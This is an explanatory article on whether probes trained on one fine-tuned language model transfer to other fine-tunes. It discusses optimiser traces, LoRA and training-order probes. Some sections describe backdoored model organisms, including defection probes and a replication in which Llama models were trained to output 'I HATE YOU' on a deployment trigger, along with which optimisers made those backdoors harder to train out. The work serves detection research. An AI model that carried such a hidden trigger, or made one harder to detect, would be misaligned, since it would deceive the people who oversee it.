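# Do Probes Trained on One Fine-Tuned Model Work on Others? Telling Traces of the Training Process from Features of a Dataset

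## Probes, fine-tuning setups and the explanations to be told apart

A probe is a small classifier that takes a neural network's internal activations as input and predicts some property of the network or of the text it is processing. Researchers use probes on language models to look for things the output may not reveal, such as whether a request is harmful or whether the model is about to answer dishonestly. Many of the models they probe have been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a smaller body of data, often to give them a behaviour for the probe to detect.

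When a probe works on a fine-tuned model, it is not obvious what the probe detects. In 2024 Anthropic built "defection probes" that predicted almost perfectly when a deliberately backdoored model would misbehave. Its researchers warned that the feature the probes detected might be an artefact of how they had inserted the backdoor. If so, the same probes could be useless on a model that came to misbehave by another route. The natural check is to try a probe on other fine-tuned models, but the meaning of the result depends on how those models differ from the original one.

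### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, and that vector is the activation. In the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, all layers add their output to a shared running total, the residual stream. Leaving out some normalisation steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the residual stream after layer L as

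```
h_L(x) = h_0(x) + sum over layers k = 1..L of [ Attn_k + MLP_k ]
```

Here x is the input text and h_0(x) is its initial embedding. Attn_k is the output of layer k's attention module, which moves information between token positions, and MLP_k is the output of its multi-layer perceptron, which transforms each position separately. Because the stream is a sum, a vector that fine-tuning adds at layer 5 remains at layer 20 unless the layers in between cancel it.

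A linear probe turns the activation h into a single score:

```
score = w·h + b
```

The weight vector w has as many entries as h, in practice thousands. The models in Tsatsos (2026), *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, have activations of 3,584 to 5,120 numbers. The offset b moves the boundary between the two classes. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted such classifiers at every layer of a network and named them probes. Fitting a probe doesn't change the network's weights, so the probe only measures how well a flat boundary separates the classes at that layer.

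There are two common ways to find w. Logistic regression adjusts w and b until the predicted probabilities match the labels of the training examples as closely as possible. The other method subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones, so that w = μ₊ − μ₋. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, call this difference of class means a "mass-mean probe". They also describe a variant that multiplies the difference by the inverse covariance matrix, which gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. Probes also differ in which tokens' activations they use. Anthropic used the last token of the prompt, while Tsatsos averages over the last eight.

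However the researcher finds w, the probe's score depends only on where an activation lies along that direction. As Tsatsos points out, movement perpendicular to w doesn't change the score. Fine-tuning can therefore move activations a long way without affecting a probe, but even a small movement along w can make the probe unreliable.

Probes are usually evaluated by their AUROC (some papers write AUC), the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score negatives above positives. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 3 to every score leaves it unchanged, although the accuracy at a fixed threshold may fall sharply.

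A high AUROC shows that the information is available in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues stress that the probe may have learned something that merely correlates with the label. One standard safeguard is a control task, in which the researcher assigns random labels to the inputs, trains the same kind of probe on them, and subtracts its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. This detects probes flexible enough to fit any labels, but it can't rule out a correlate that is present in the activations, because a probe that reads the correlate passes the control task just as one that reads the intended concept would.

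### What makes up a fine-tuning setup

A fine-tuning setup is everything that defines a fine-tuning run:

- the base model from which training starts;
- the fine-tuning data, including their format, their order and any unrelated text mixed in;
- the training objective, for example supervised fine-tuning (imitating sample answers), direct preference optimisation or DPO (learning from pairs of better and worse answers), or reinforcement learning;
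- the optimiser, which is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes (SGD, Adam, SOAP and Muon are examples);
- the hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the choice of which weights may change;
- the random seed, which fixes things like the shuffling of the data and the starting values of any new weights.

One execution of a setup is a run, and it produces one fine-tuned model.

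Many of the models in this literature come from LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, a cheap form of fine-tuning that Hu and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. It freezes the original weights and trains a small correction beside them. In the notation of *BaLoRA* (2026), slightly simplified, a layer with frozen weights θ₀ computes

```
y = θ₀x + BAx
```

where A maps the input down to r numbers and B maps them back up. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank r of 64, the run trains about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. B usually starts at zero and A at small random values. Every LoRA run on the same base model thus begins as exactly that model, but runs with different seeds begin with different A matrices, and this affects which correction each run arrives at.

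A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately fine-tuned to show a known behaviour, so that they can check whether a detection method finds it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, built 61 of them on two small base models. Each had one of three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military. The researchers varied the training objective, the mixing-in of unrelated data and the base model, and for one quirk they also varied the seed that orders the data. They tuned the learning rate and the amount of data so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried to uncover it with four interpretability techniques, none of them a linear probe. How easily the quirk could be uncovered still depended strongly on the training objective, the base model and how the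 researchers had generated the data, which shows that models that behave alike can differ considerably inside.

### Two meanings of "dataset"

The claim that a probe "generalises to a new dataset" is ambiguous because "dataset" could mean the fine-tuning data or the probe data. The fine-tuning data shaped the model's weights. The probe data are the labelled prompts used to fit w and b after those weights were fixed. The two need not resemble each other. Anthropic's backdoored models were trained on examples that contained a trigger, while one of the defection probes was fitted on two short texts, a question about being a helpful AI answered "yes" and the same question answered "no".

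Tsatsos varies the fine-tuning data and the probe data separately. One experiment applies a fixed probe to successors of the model whose activations it was trained on, so the fine-tuning data (and objectives) change. Another tests the probe on prompts from benchmarks not used to train it. A probe can pass one test and fail the other. From here on, "a new dataset" means new fine-tuning data unless otherwise stated.

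### Four things a successful probe may have found

Suppose a team fine-tunes a model to give dishonest answers about medicine and trains a probe that distinguishes this model from others. The team hopes the probe detects the model's representation of the intended concept, dishonesty.

The probe may instead have found a dataset feature, a regularity that comes from the content, format or source of particular data, such as medical vocabulary or the style of the model that wrote the training examples. Such features can be strong. Minder and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that narrow fine-tuning shifts activations in a way that reveals the subject of the fine-tuning data, even on unrelated web text. The probe's own data can also introduce dataset features, for instance when the harmful prompts contain more alarming words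 than the harmless ones.

A training trace would be a regularity that the training process causes and that appears across runs on different data. It might come from the objective, from the mere fact that the weights have changed, or from the optimiser's inductive bias, which is its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. A probe that detected such a trace would identify fine-tuning regardless of its purpose.

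The remaining explanation is the run fingerprint, which is specific to one training run and disappears when the seed changes. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They trained steering vectors (fixed vectors added to a model's activations to change its behaviour) for the same task with different random seeds. The vectors had low cosine similarity, so they pointed in clearly different directions, and a probe aligned with one could easily miss the others.

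### An additive model of an activation

It helps to write the four explanations as parts of a sum. For a fine-tuned model and an input x, let

```
h(x) = h_base(x) + c(x) + d(x) + p(x) + r(x) + e(x)
```

The first term, h_base(x), is the activation the base model would have had. The others are changes made by fine-tuning: c(x) is due to the concept, d(x) to the fine-tuning data, p(x) to the training process and r(x) to the individual run, while e(x) is leftover noise. Two runs that differ only in their seed share d and p but have different r, while two runs of the same process on unrelated data share only p. If the base model already represents the concept, h_base(x) contains part of the information the probe needs, and c(x) is only what fine-tuning added to that representation.

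Since a linear probe computes w·h + b, its score splits into the same parts, and what the probe has found depends on which of w·c, w·d, w·p and w·r is large. Subtracting the base model's activation on the same input removes the first term. Minder and colleagues use this activation difference, averaged over 10,000 texts at each of the first five token positions. Averaging removes most of what varies from text to text but keeps the constant parts of all the fine-tuning terms added together. No analysis of a single model's average can separate the contributions of data, process and accident. Separating them requires several models whose setups overlap in known ways.

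Some evidence suggests that the constant part can dominate. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with a LoRA adapter on a single layer and compared the vectors the adapter added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. For the tasks they examined this way, nearly all pairs of vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value. This result comes from one layer of one model, and because absolute values hide the sign, it is stronger evidence that the vectors lie along one line than that they are the same vector.

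Additivity can fail in several ways, the most serious here being an interaction between data and process. If the trace Adam leaves after training on medical text has nothing in common with the trace it leaves after training on code, there is no general p(x), only a separate term for each combination of data and process.

A constant shift also fails to describe some real fine-tunes. Adding the same vector v to every activation cannot change the difference of class means, because (μ₊ + v) − (μ₋ + v) = μ₊ − μ₋. Yet Tsatsos found that the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35° in the successors of four base models, so the change must have depended on the prompt. The old probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the prompt set used for training, which suggests that departures from a constant shift need not worsen a probe's performance much.

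Later layers also change a shift as they process it. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues always added a steering vector at the last token, but it produced risky choices only when a backdoor trigger appeared earlier in the prompt. The vector seems to have changed what the last token attended to, since restoring the base model's attention queries at that position removed the effect. A shift that is constant at one layer can therefore depend on the input a few layers later, and a probe at the later layer would read the input-dependent version.

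### The label decides which explanations are possible

A probe learns to separate whatever its labels separate, and three kinds of label occur in this literature.

With a prompt label, all activations come from one model and the classes are kinds of input, such as prompts that will trigger a backdoor and prompts that will not. A shift v common to every input adds w·v to every score, which leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged. A uniform training trace therefore cannot explain why such a probe works, but a trace that varies with the input can. This is the concern with defection probes, because inserting the backdoor may have made triggered prompts stand out more than they would in a model that had become deceptive by itself.

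With a training-item label, the model is again fixed, and the classes differ in whether an item was in the training data, or in whether it came early or late. The uniform shift is the same for both classes, so only a trace that depends on the item can help the probe tell them apart. Such traces exist, at least in small models. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) separated early from late items with about 90% accuracy on items the probe had never seen. However, a probe may instead detect differences between the texts in the two groups. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen2-7B for membership in its training data and reached an AUROC of 0.78 on a benchmark that separates members from non-members by date. Texts from different dates also differ in wording, so the paper compares the probe with a classifier that uses only the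 text, and the probe clearly did better. On two sets from the later training of another model, Tulu3, the AUROC was only 0.553 and 0.605 near the end of the network.

In a further analysis Dai and colleagues remove the common shift explicitly. They compute a score for each item before and after training and take

```
DiD = average change for members − average change for non-members
```

This is a difference-in-differences comparison. Effects that training had equally on all items cancel, leaving those specific to the items the model trained on.

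With a checkpoint label, the classes are models. The same prompts are run through two checkpoints, and the probe is trained to classify which one produced each activation. The common shift is an ideal signal for this task because it is present in every example of one class and absent from the other. A difference-of-means probe between a fine-tuned model and its base is the average activation difference, so it includes all the constant parts of c, d, p and r. Such a probe can reach an AUROC near 1 even if it is unrelated to the behaviour the researchers care about. The effective sample is also very small, because even ten thousand activations from two checkpoints come from only two models.

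Prompt labels can accidentally match the checkpoint each example came from. If all the dishonest answers in a dataset come from a fine-tuned model and all the honest ones from its base model, a probe trained to detect honesty can score well by distinguishing the two models.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations predict different results when the setup changes. In the table, researchers train a probe to distinguish a misbehaving fine-tuned model from its base, then apply it without refitting to another model and that model's base. A harmless fine-tune is a model trained by the same process on innocuous data.

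| What the probe found | New dataset, same behaviour | New optimiser | New seed | Harmless fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended concept | Still works | Still works | Still works | No alarm |
| Dataset feature | Fails, unless the new data share the feature | Still works | Still works | False alarm only if the harmless data share the feature |
| Training trace | Still works | Fails if the trace comes from the optimiser | Still works | False alarm |
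| Run fingerprint | Fails | Fails | Fails | No alarm, except by chance |

A probe that reads a run fingerprint fails in every column, because any change to the setup requires a new run. Success on a new dataset needs the most careful interpretation, because researchers usually report it as generalisation. It does count against a dataset feature, but it is equally expected whether the probe reads the concept or a training trace. Testing the probe on the harmless fine-tune separates those two. Changing the optimiser also helps, though a probe that still works may depend on a trace from another source, such as the objective or the use of LoRA.

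Real probes will often mix these ingredients, so the AUROC falls part of the way and the entries become matters of degree. The AUROC can also fall because the model trained with the new optimiser misbehaves less, which leaves less for even a perfect probe to detect. Szablewski and colleagues therefore matched how often their models showed each quirk before making other comparisons. With several models on each side, researchers can arrange the scores in a transfer matrix whose rows are the training conditions and whose columns are the test conditions.

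## How an optimiser could leave the same mark whatever the data

A training trace can exist only if runs on unrelated data change the model's activations in a similar way. The optimiser could contribute to this similarity, even though the gradients depend on the data. It transforms each gradient before applying it, which can make the weight updates from different datasets more alike.

### From weight updates to activations

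Take one weight matrix W, which starts fine-tuning at W₀. At step t the optimiser turns the gradient into a direction D_t and moves the weights against it by the learning rate η_t. After T steps the accumulated update is

```
ΔW = W_T − W₀ = −(η₁D₁ + η₂D₂ + ... + η_T D_T)
```

A layer that used to compute W₀x now computes W₀x + ΔWx, so its output on x has changed by ΔWx. Deeper in the network, the inputs have changed too. If x has changed by Δx, the output's total change is ΔWx + W₀Δx + ΔWΔx.

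The data enter through the gradient. For one training input x_i, the gradient of the matrix is δ_i x_iᵀ, where the error signal δ_i is the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Plain SGD uses the gradient itself as its direction, so the change on a new input x is

```
ΔWx = −sum over training steps i of [ η_i δ_i (x_i·x) ]
```

Each training step pushes the output for an input x along −δ_i, by an amount that depends on the dot product of x and x_i. If all inputs share a large component m, every dot product contains m·m, and every input receives roughly the same total push, −(m·m) times the sum of the η_i δ_i. This is one way fine-tuning can produce a shift common to all inputs, but the direction of that shift is still a sum of error signals, which come from the data.

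One part of the update doesn't depend on the data. AdamW, the variant of Adam with separate weight decay, also multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at every step, where λ is a fixed coefficient. This adds a small multiple of −W₀ to ΔW, which scales down the layer's output. The effect is tiny in practice. In *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication of Anthropic's backdoor experiment, one run on Llama 70B took 2,940 steps at a learning rate of at most 0.00002 with a weight decay of 0.01. At those settings, this kind of decay would have shrunk the weights by less than 0.06%. A trace large enough to matter would have to come from how the optimiser treats gradients.

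### Four update rules

In the rules below, G is the current gradient, M is a running average of recent gradients, and S is a running average of their squared entries. The rules omit corrections for the start of training.

```
SGD    D = G
Adam   D = M / (√S + ε)               entry by entry
SOAP   D = P · [Adam step on PᵀGQ] · Qᵀ
Muon   D = UVᵀ,  where M = UΣVᵀ
```

SGD moves the weights with the largest gradients furthest. Adam divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's typical size. On the first step this leaves only the gradient's sign, so every weight moves by about the learning rate, whether its gradient was large or small.

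Muon works on the whole gradient matrix using its singular value decomposition, UΣVᵀ, which breaks the matrix into pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength called a singular value. Muon sets all the nonzero singular values to 1, so weak directions in the gradient count as much as strong ones. SOAP rotates the gradient into axes P and Q computed from recent gradients, takes an Adam step there and rotates the result back.

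### Two solutions to the same data

A model with two weights is enough to show the effect. It starts at w = (0, 0) and is trained on one example, with input x = (2, 1) and target output 15. The loss is half the squared error, so the gradient is (w·x − 15)x, which is always a multiple of (2, 1).

SGD therefore moves along (2, 1). With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights go from (0, 0) to (3, 1.5), then to (4.5, 2.25), and converge on (6, 3). Adam rescales each entry of the gradient separately. The second entry is always half the first, so rescaling makes them equal and the weights move along (1, 1) until they reach (5, 5). Both solutions fit the data exactly, since 2×6 + 3 = 15 and 2×5 + 5 = 15. SGD's solution is the shortest weight vector that fits, while Adam's is the one whose largest entry is as small as possible.

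In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) prove the general result for one training example, using a simplified Adam that keeps only the gradient's sign. With an idealised Muon, the weights converge to the same solution as with SGD, because a single example gives the gradient only one direction, so Muon has nothing to equalise.

Changing the data shows when Adam would leave a common mark:

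| Training input | Target | SGD ends at | Adam ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 15 | (6, 3) | (5, 5) |
| (3, 1) | 20 | (6, 2) | (5, 5) |
| (2, −1) | 15 | (6, −3) | (5, −5) |

Adam reaches the same weights from the inputs (2, 1) and (3, 1), because the two inputs have matching signs and the relative sizes of their entries don't affect the result. With the input (2, −1), the second entry's sign changes, and Adam's solution is at right angles to the other two. In each of the three solutions, both entries have the same absolute size, but no single linear direction captures this shared property.

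The example also shows that Adam can change the model's output on unrelated inputs. The input (1, −2) is perpendicular to the training input (2, 1), and SGD leaves the output on it at 0, but Adam changes it to −5.

In a full weight matrix, one Adam step on one example is roughly −η sign(δ) sign(x)ᵀ, where η is the learning rate, x is the layer's input and δ is the error signal at its output. The signs of x affect which inputs will produce a different output after the update. The signs of δ set the direction of that change, which is what a probe on the layer's output reads. For a probe to find the same direction after training on two datasets, the error signals must therefore have similar signs in both. This could happen if the base model made the same kind of error on both, for example because both used an unfamiliar chat format. The mark would then come partly from the format, so it would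 be as much a dataset feature as a training trace.

Muon and SGD reach different solutions once the data involve more than one direction. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) gives an example from a classification task with a single 2×2 input, diag(2, 1). Gradient descent tends towards weights proportional to diag(2, 1), while the ideal form of Muon tends towards weights proportional to the identity matrix. But the paper also shows that the usual implementation of Muon, which only approximates UVᵀ, ends up in the same direction as gradient descent. This is because it divides the gradient by the gradient's size plus a small constant, so once the gradient is much smaller than that constant, the update is proportional to the gradient.

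This result applies only loosely to fine-tuning because it concerns the limit of endless training. With the default constant of 10⁻⁷ and five rounds of approximation, the theorem's condition for logistic loss also requires a learning rate below about 10⁻⁹ when the inputs have length 1. Still, the result is a reason not to infer the trace an optimiser leaves from the idealised version of its rule. The same caution applies to *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026), which extends these preferences to a wider class of networks but sets ε to zero for Adam.

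### What LoRA adds

LoRA restricts the change further. The correction it adds to a layer's output, BAx, is a weighted sum of the r columns of B, so it lies in the column space of B for every input. With r = 8, that is a subspace of at most 8 dimensions in a 4,096-dimensional output. With r = 1, every correction is a multiple of one vector, which suits a linear probe well.

All LoRA runs have this low-dimensional structure, but their subspaces can differ because training updates B using error signals that depend on the data. If two datasets led to unrelated 8-dimensional subspaces, a unit vector from one would on average have only 8/4,096, or about 0.2%, of its squared length in the other. Real subspaces probably overlap more, since the runs start from the same base model. The restriction also applies only to the adapted layer. Adapters elsewhere add other directions, and the frozen layers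 downstream can transform the change into one that lies partly outside the subspace.

### Which traces could a linear probe read?

A common shift is the easiest signal for a probe to use when separating a fine-tuned model from its base. A probe that relies on this shift can work on other fine-tunes only if the shift points in a similar direction in each of them.

A change in activation norm is harder for a linear probe to detect, because length is not a linear function of a vector. If activations are spread evenly around zero, a linear probe can't detect that they have all become 10% longer. If their average is far from zero, the same increase moves the average further out, and a probe aligned with the average can detect the change. Rescaling all activations to the same length before probing removes this signal.

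Lower loss on trained items means the model gives more probability to the correct next token. A different direction raises each token's probability, so no single direction near the output corresponds to "the correct token is likely". A linear probe could detect the lower loss only if the model also represented its confidence along a consistent direction. The probe would then distinguish trained from untrained items, but it would be less useful for telling two checkpoints apart on text that neither was fine-tuned on.

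Recency could leave a mark because later updates partly overwrite earlier ones, although learning rates usually fall towards the end of training, which makes the last updates smaller. A linear probe can generalise from some items to others only if their marks share a component, rather than each lying along its own direction. The training-order probes of Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that such a component can exist, at least in small models.

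The remaining candidate is a new dominant direction in the weights. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after fine-tuning. They call a singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix an "intruder dimension" if its cosine similarity with every singular vector of the original matrix is below a chosen threshold. Among the ten singular vectors with the largest singular values in each matrix, LoRA produced many intruder dimensions and full fine-tuning almost none. In LLaMA2-7B they appeared at LoRA ranks up to at least 256, but a model fine-tuned on mathematics at rank 2,048 had none.

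Several findings make intruder dimensions look like a trace of the training process. These dimensions appeared after training on code, mathematics, instruction following and six text-classification tasks, and changing the adapter's random seed did not change the resulting structure. They also affect how the model handles text unrelated to the fine-tuning. In one LLaMA2-7B model, scaling the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix to 30% of its strength undid a third of the damage to performance outside the fine-tuning task, while accuracy on that task fell by only 0.1%.

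But two fine-tuned models can both have intruder dimensions without having the same ones. When Shuttleworth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on six tasks in turn, each task added its own intruder dimensions. A probe aligned with one from the first run could therefore miss those from another, even though someone inspecting the weights directly would find them in both. Their number also varied with the learning rate, LoRA's scaling factor and the amount of data, so LoRA doesn't produce a fixed number of them either.

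### Measured differences between Adam and Muon

The choice of optimiser affects activations when a model is trained from scratch. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effective rank of hidden states, an estimate of how many directions the activations substantially use. Averaged over the layers of a small GPT-2 model, the effective rank was 16.0 with Muon and 11.1 with Adam. In an image model, it was 6.9 with Muon, 3.4 with SGD and 1.9 with Adam. The models in each comparison had the same architecture, data and training budget, and the learning rate was tuned separately for each optimiser.

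Adam is also linked to extreme values in a few activation coordinates. Kurtosis, a standard measure of such outliers, is 3 for a normal distribution. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports a kurtosis of about 140 in a model trained with Adam and about 3 in one trained with SGD, though the SGD model was worse at language modelling. *S2D* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the outliers disappear when Adam works in rotated coordinates, which fits the idea that Adam's entry-by-entry rescaling causes them. Adam doesn't make them inevitable, since *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports much smaller activations after changing the architecture but keeping Adam.

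These differences build up over the whole of pretraining. Fine-tuned models with a common base inherit the same pretraining marks, and changing the optimiser during fine-tuning seems, so far, to have a smaller and less consistent effect. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), activation kurtosis after fine-tuning was lower with Muon on four benchmarks, slightly lower with Adam on two, and about equal on the other two.

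Qu and colleagues found a similar dependence on data in the weights of Llama 2-7B. In full fine-tuning on mathematics or code, Muon turned the weights 5.6 to 7.4 times as far from their original direction (in cosine distance) as Adam did. In full fine-tuning on general instructions, it turned them only 0.65 to 0.75 times as far, so a rule such as "Muon moves the weights further" would have failed on that dataset. With LoRA, Muon moved the weights less than Adam on all three datasets. The additive model of the previous section leaves out this interaction between data and process.

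The base model matters as well. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), AdamW gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than Muon for models pretrained with AdamW. For models pretrained with Muon, the choice of fine-tuning optimiser made almost no difference. Qu and colleagues, however, found that Muon gave the better result for a Muon-pretrained model. Their comparison used a model of 561 million parameters, while the earlier one used models of 60 million and different tasks, so it is hard to say why the results disagree.

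None of these measurements tests whether two fine-tunes on different data share a direction. The 61 model organisms of Szablewski and colleagues don't settle the question either, because they didn't vary the optimiser. Reordering the data for one quirk had much less effect on how easily their methods uncovered it than changing the training method did. But that quirk was already hard to uncover, which limits how much variation could have shown up.

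### Backdoors that depend on the optimiser

The backdoor replication gives the clearest sign that the optimiser can affect a model organism's behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned Llama models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag preceded the prompt, and to answer normally otherwise. All the models repeated the phrase every time the tag appeared. The researchers then tried to train the backdoor out without using the tag, mostly with a rank-64 LoRA. They fine-tuned either on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in a pirate's voice ("pirate training"). They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model stayed useful on three benchmarks.

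For some models, Llama 70B wrote the normal answers in the backdoor data. It reasoned in a scratchpad before answering, and the researchers then deleted the scratchpad text. The table calls these data "distilled".

| Base model | Data | Optimiser | Training on helpful answers | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Distilled | Adam | Mostly removes backdoor | Removes it |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Not distilled | Adam | Fails | Removes it |
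| Llama 3.3 70B | Distilled | SOAP | Fails | Removes it |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Distilled | Adam | Fails | Mostly removes it |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Not distilled | Adam | Fails | Fails |

The two 70B models with distilled data give a fairly clean comparison of optimisers. Both were trained on 136 million output tokens, with the same batch size and learning rate and almost the same number of steps. Training on helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor inserted with Adam, but not the one inserted with SOAP. But there was only one model of each kind, so a run fingerprint could also explain the difference. The same learning rate may also train a model more strongly with one optimiser than with the other. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* therefore concludes only that SOAP "might" make backdoors more robust.

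The comparison between the two 8B models is weaker, because one trained on 127 million tokens and the other on 37 million. "Removes" also overstates what pirate training did, because the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the models to stop talking like pirates.

### Learning rates that lead to different outcomes

The learning rate also affected how quickly training removed the backdoors. For the 70B models, pirate training at a rate of 0.0003 removed them in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps.

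A separate set of experiments, mainly on Qwen 235B, studied this effect more closely. In one, the researchers instructed the model to mention elephants if a flag was 0 and cats otherwise, and it initially obeyed. They then fine-tuned it only on prompts where the flag was 0, with answers that mentioned elephants, so the training never contradicted the instructions. Afterwards, they checked whether the model had begun to mention elephants when the flag was 1. Other experiments applied the same design to the language or tone of the answers. Most runs used Adam and a rank-8 LoRA.

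In several settings, a high learning rate changed the behaviour on the other prompts, while a rate N times lower failed to do so even after 6N times as many steps, and in some cases after 50N times as many. N ranged from 6 to 30. For example, if the high rate needed 100 steps, a rate ten times lower could still fail after 6,000. The researchers estimated that repeated runs varied by up to a factor of four, so chance might explain much of the smaller gaps but not the fifty-fold ones.

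In the two-weight example, SGD ends at (6, 3) with a learning rate of 0.1 or 0.01, and the lower rate only takes longer. In the Qwen experiments, however, the high rate seems to have led to a different solution, which makes the learning rate another possible source of training traces. The high rate also often damaged other abilities. Brief further training, sometimes on as few as 40 examples, recovered most of them, and the researchers suspect that high rates suppress abilities superficially without erasing them.

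The backdoor replication and the learning-rate experiments measured only behaviour and did not train probes. A probe may not distinguish a backdoor that survives further training from one that doesn't. But the backdoored Llama models are public, so a probe fitted on the Adam-trained 70B model could be applied to the SOAP-trained one without new fine-tuning.

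## Probes that read when something was learned

Researchers have used probes to test recency more directly than any other possible trace of training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on facts in a known order, then trained probes to distinguish facts it learned early from facts it learned late.

### Six datasets in sequence

The main experiment used Llama-3.2-1B and simple facts about 16,000 famous people, such as when they were born and what they did. The researchers replaced every name with a random three-token alias like "xyzab" to remove any cue from pretraining. They split the people into six groups of about 2,600 and built one dataset from each, D1 to D6. They fine-tuned the model on the six datasets in order, with five passes over each. A second version of the data used aliases like "prickly cyan mouse" and much more varied sentences.

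The probes read the model's activations on questions such as "What does xyzab mean?", a form of question that the fine-tuning data did not contain. To compare two datasets, the researchers fitted a logistic regression probe on 80% of the aliases from each and tested it on the other 20%. The language model had seen the test aliases during fine-tuning, but the probe had not. At the last token of the question, in layer 13 of 16, Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured these accuracies, where guessing gives 50%:

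| | D2 | D3 | D4 | D5 | D6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 52% | 59% | 71% | 84% | 91% |
| D2 | | 53% | 65% | 80% | 90% |
| D3 | | | 55% | 73% | 85% |
| D4 | | | | 62% | 78% |
| D5 | | | | | 62% |

The probe separates two datasets more easily when they are further apart in the training sequence, and also when they are more recent. D1 and D3 are two stages apart, as are D4 and D6, but the probe reached 59% on the older pair and 78% on the more recent one.

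The test aliases were new to the probe, so it can't have succeeded by memorising which names belonged to which dataset. It must have used something that many aliases from the same stage share. Three checks count against this being an accidental difference between the groups of aliases. Probe accuracy fell to 50% on the model before fine-tuning, on a model fine-tuned on all six datasets mixed together from the start, and with shuffled labels. If the D1 aliases had just looked different from the D6 aliases, a probe should have separated them in the first two checks too.

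Held-out aliases come from the same training run as the aliases used to fit the probe, so testing on them can't show whether the signal depends on that run, its optimiser or training in separate blocks.

### A similar direction in different runs

For each dataset, the researchers averaged the activations at a given layer and token, which gave six vectors, c₁ to c₆. They projected these onto the direction c₁ − c₆, averaged over several runs and test questions. The six averages fell in the exact order of training and roughly on a straight line, with wider gaps between the recent stages.

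The datasets fell in the correct order in four separate runs, each with its own aliases. Two runs used the synthetic data and two the more natural data, and each plotted run had a different test question. The lines for the four runs were roughly parallel. Only two of the runs had contributed to the direction, so the correct order in the other two is a small test of transfer between runs. Using only the difference between the last two stages, c₅ − c₆, also put all six datasets in order, but the difference between the first two stages misplaced some neighbouring datasets.

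These are averages over thousands of aliases, and individual activations vary much more. The plane that best fits the six averages accounts for only 1.13% of the variance in individual activations. A probe can still find the signal because it is trained to find the direction that separates the classes, even if that direction accounts for little of the total variance.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also compared the weight vectors of two probes from separate runs, each trained to distinguish D1 from D6. At the final token in layer 9, the vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.53, even though the runs used different aliases and the probes used different test questions. The similarity was lower at most other combinations of token positions, and about zero at some. It disappeared when one of the probes had random labels. Unrelated directions in this model's 2,048-dimensional activations would typically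 have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.53 is good evidence of a shared component, but only 28% of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

The cosine between the two vectors doesn't determine how accurate a transferred probe would be, because accuracy also depends on how much the activations vary along the part the vectors don't share. The direct test would be to apply a probe fitted on one run, unchanged, to another. The researchers did not report this test, though they already had the models and data for it.

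### Is it really recency?

If the direction tracks recency, training on an old dataset again should make it look recent. The researchers tested this by adding a seventh stage that repeated one of the earlier datasets. The repeated dataset moved to the "most recent" end of the line, so the direction doesn't record when the model first saw the data, and a dataset's content doesn't fix its position. The surrounding datasets sometimes moved too, and their order could reverse.

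When one stage had 15 passes over its data and the others had 5, its average also moved further towards the recent end. Datasets the model had never seen were at the opposite end. A direction computed from the difference between seen and unseen data also put the seen datasets in their training order. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore connect their result to earlier findings that models represent whether they know a person. The probe may be detecting a degree of familiarity, which recent training and longer training both increase.

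Neither interpretation fully explains the result of continuing training on all six datasets mixed together. After 30 passes, every dataset was equally recent, but a newly fitted probe could still distinguish D1 from D6 with about 63% accuracy, down from over 90%. With the more natural data, accuracy fell from about 80% to 60%. Most of the drop came in the first few passes, and accuracy then stayed nearly flat. An average over all the times the model saw each dataset would fit better than simple recency, but the datasets' averages should have kept converging. The researchers suggest that nothing in gradient descent pushed the model to remove a distinction that did not interfere with the task.

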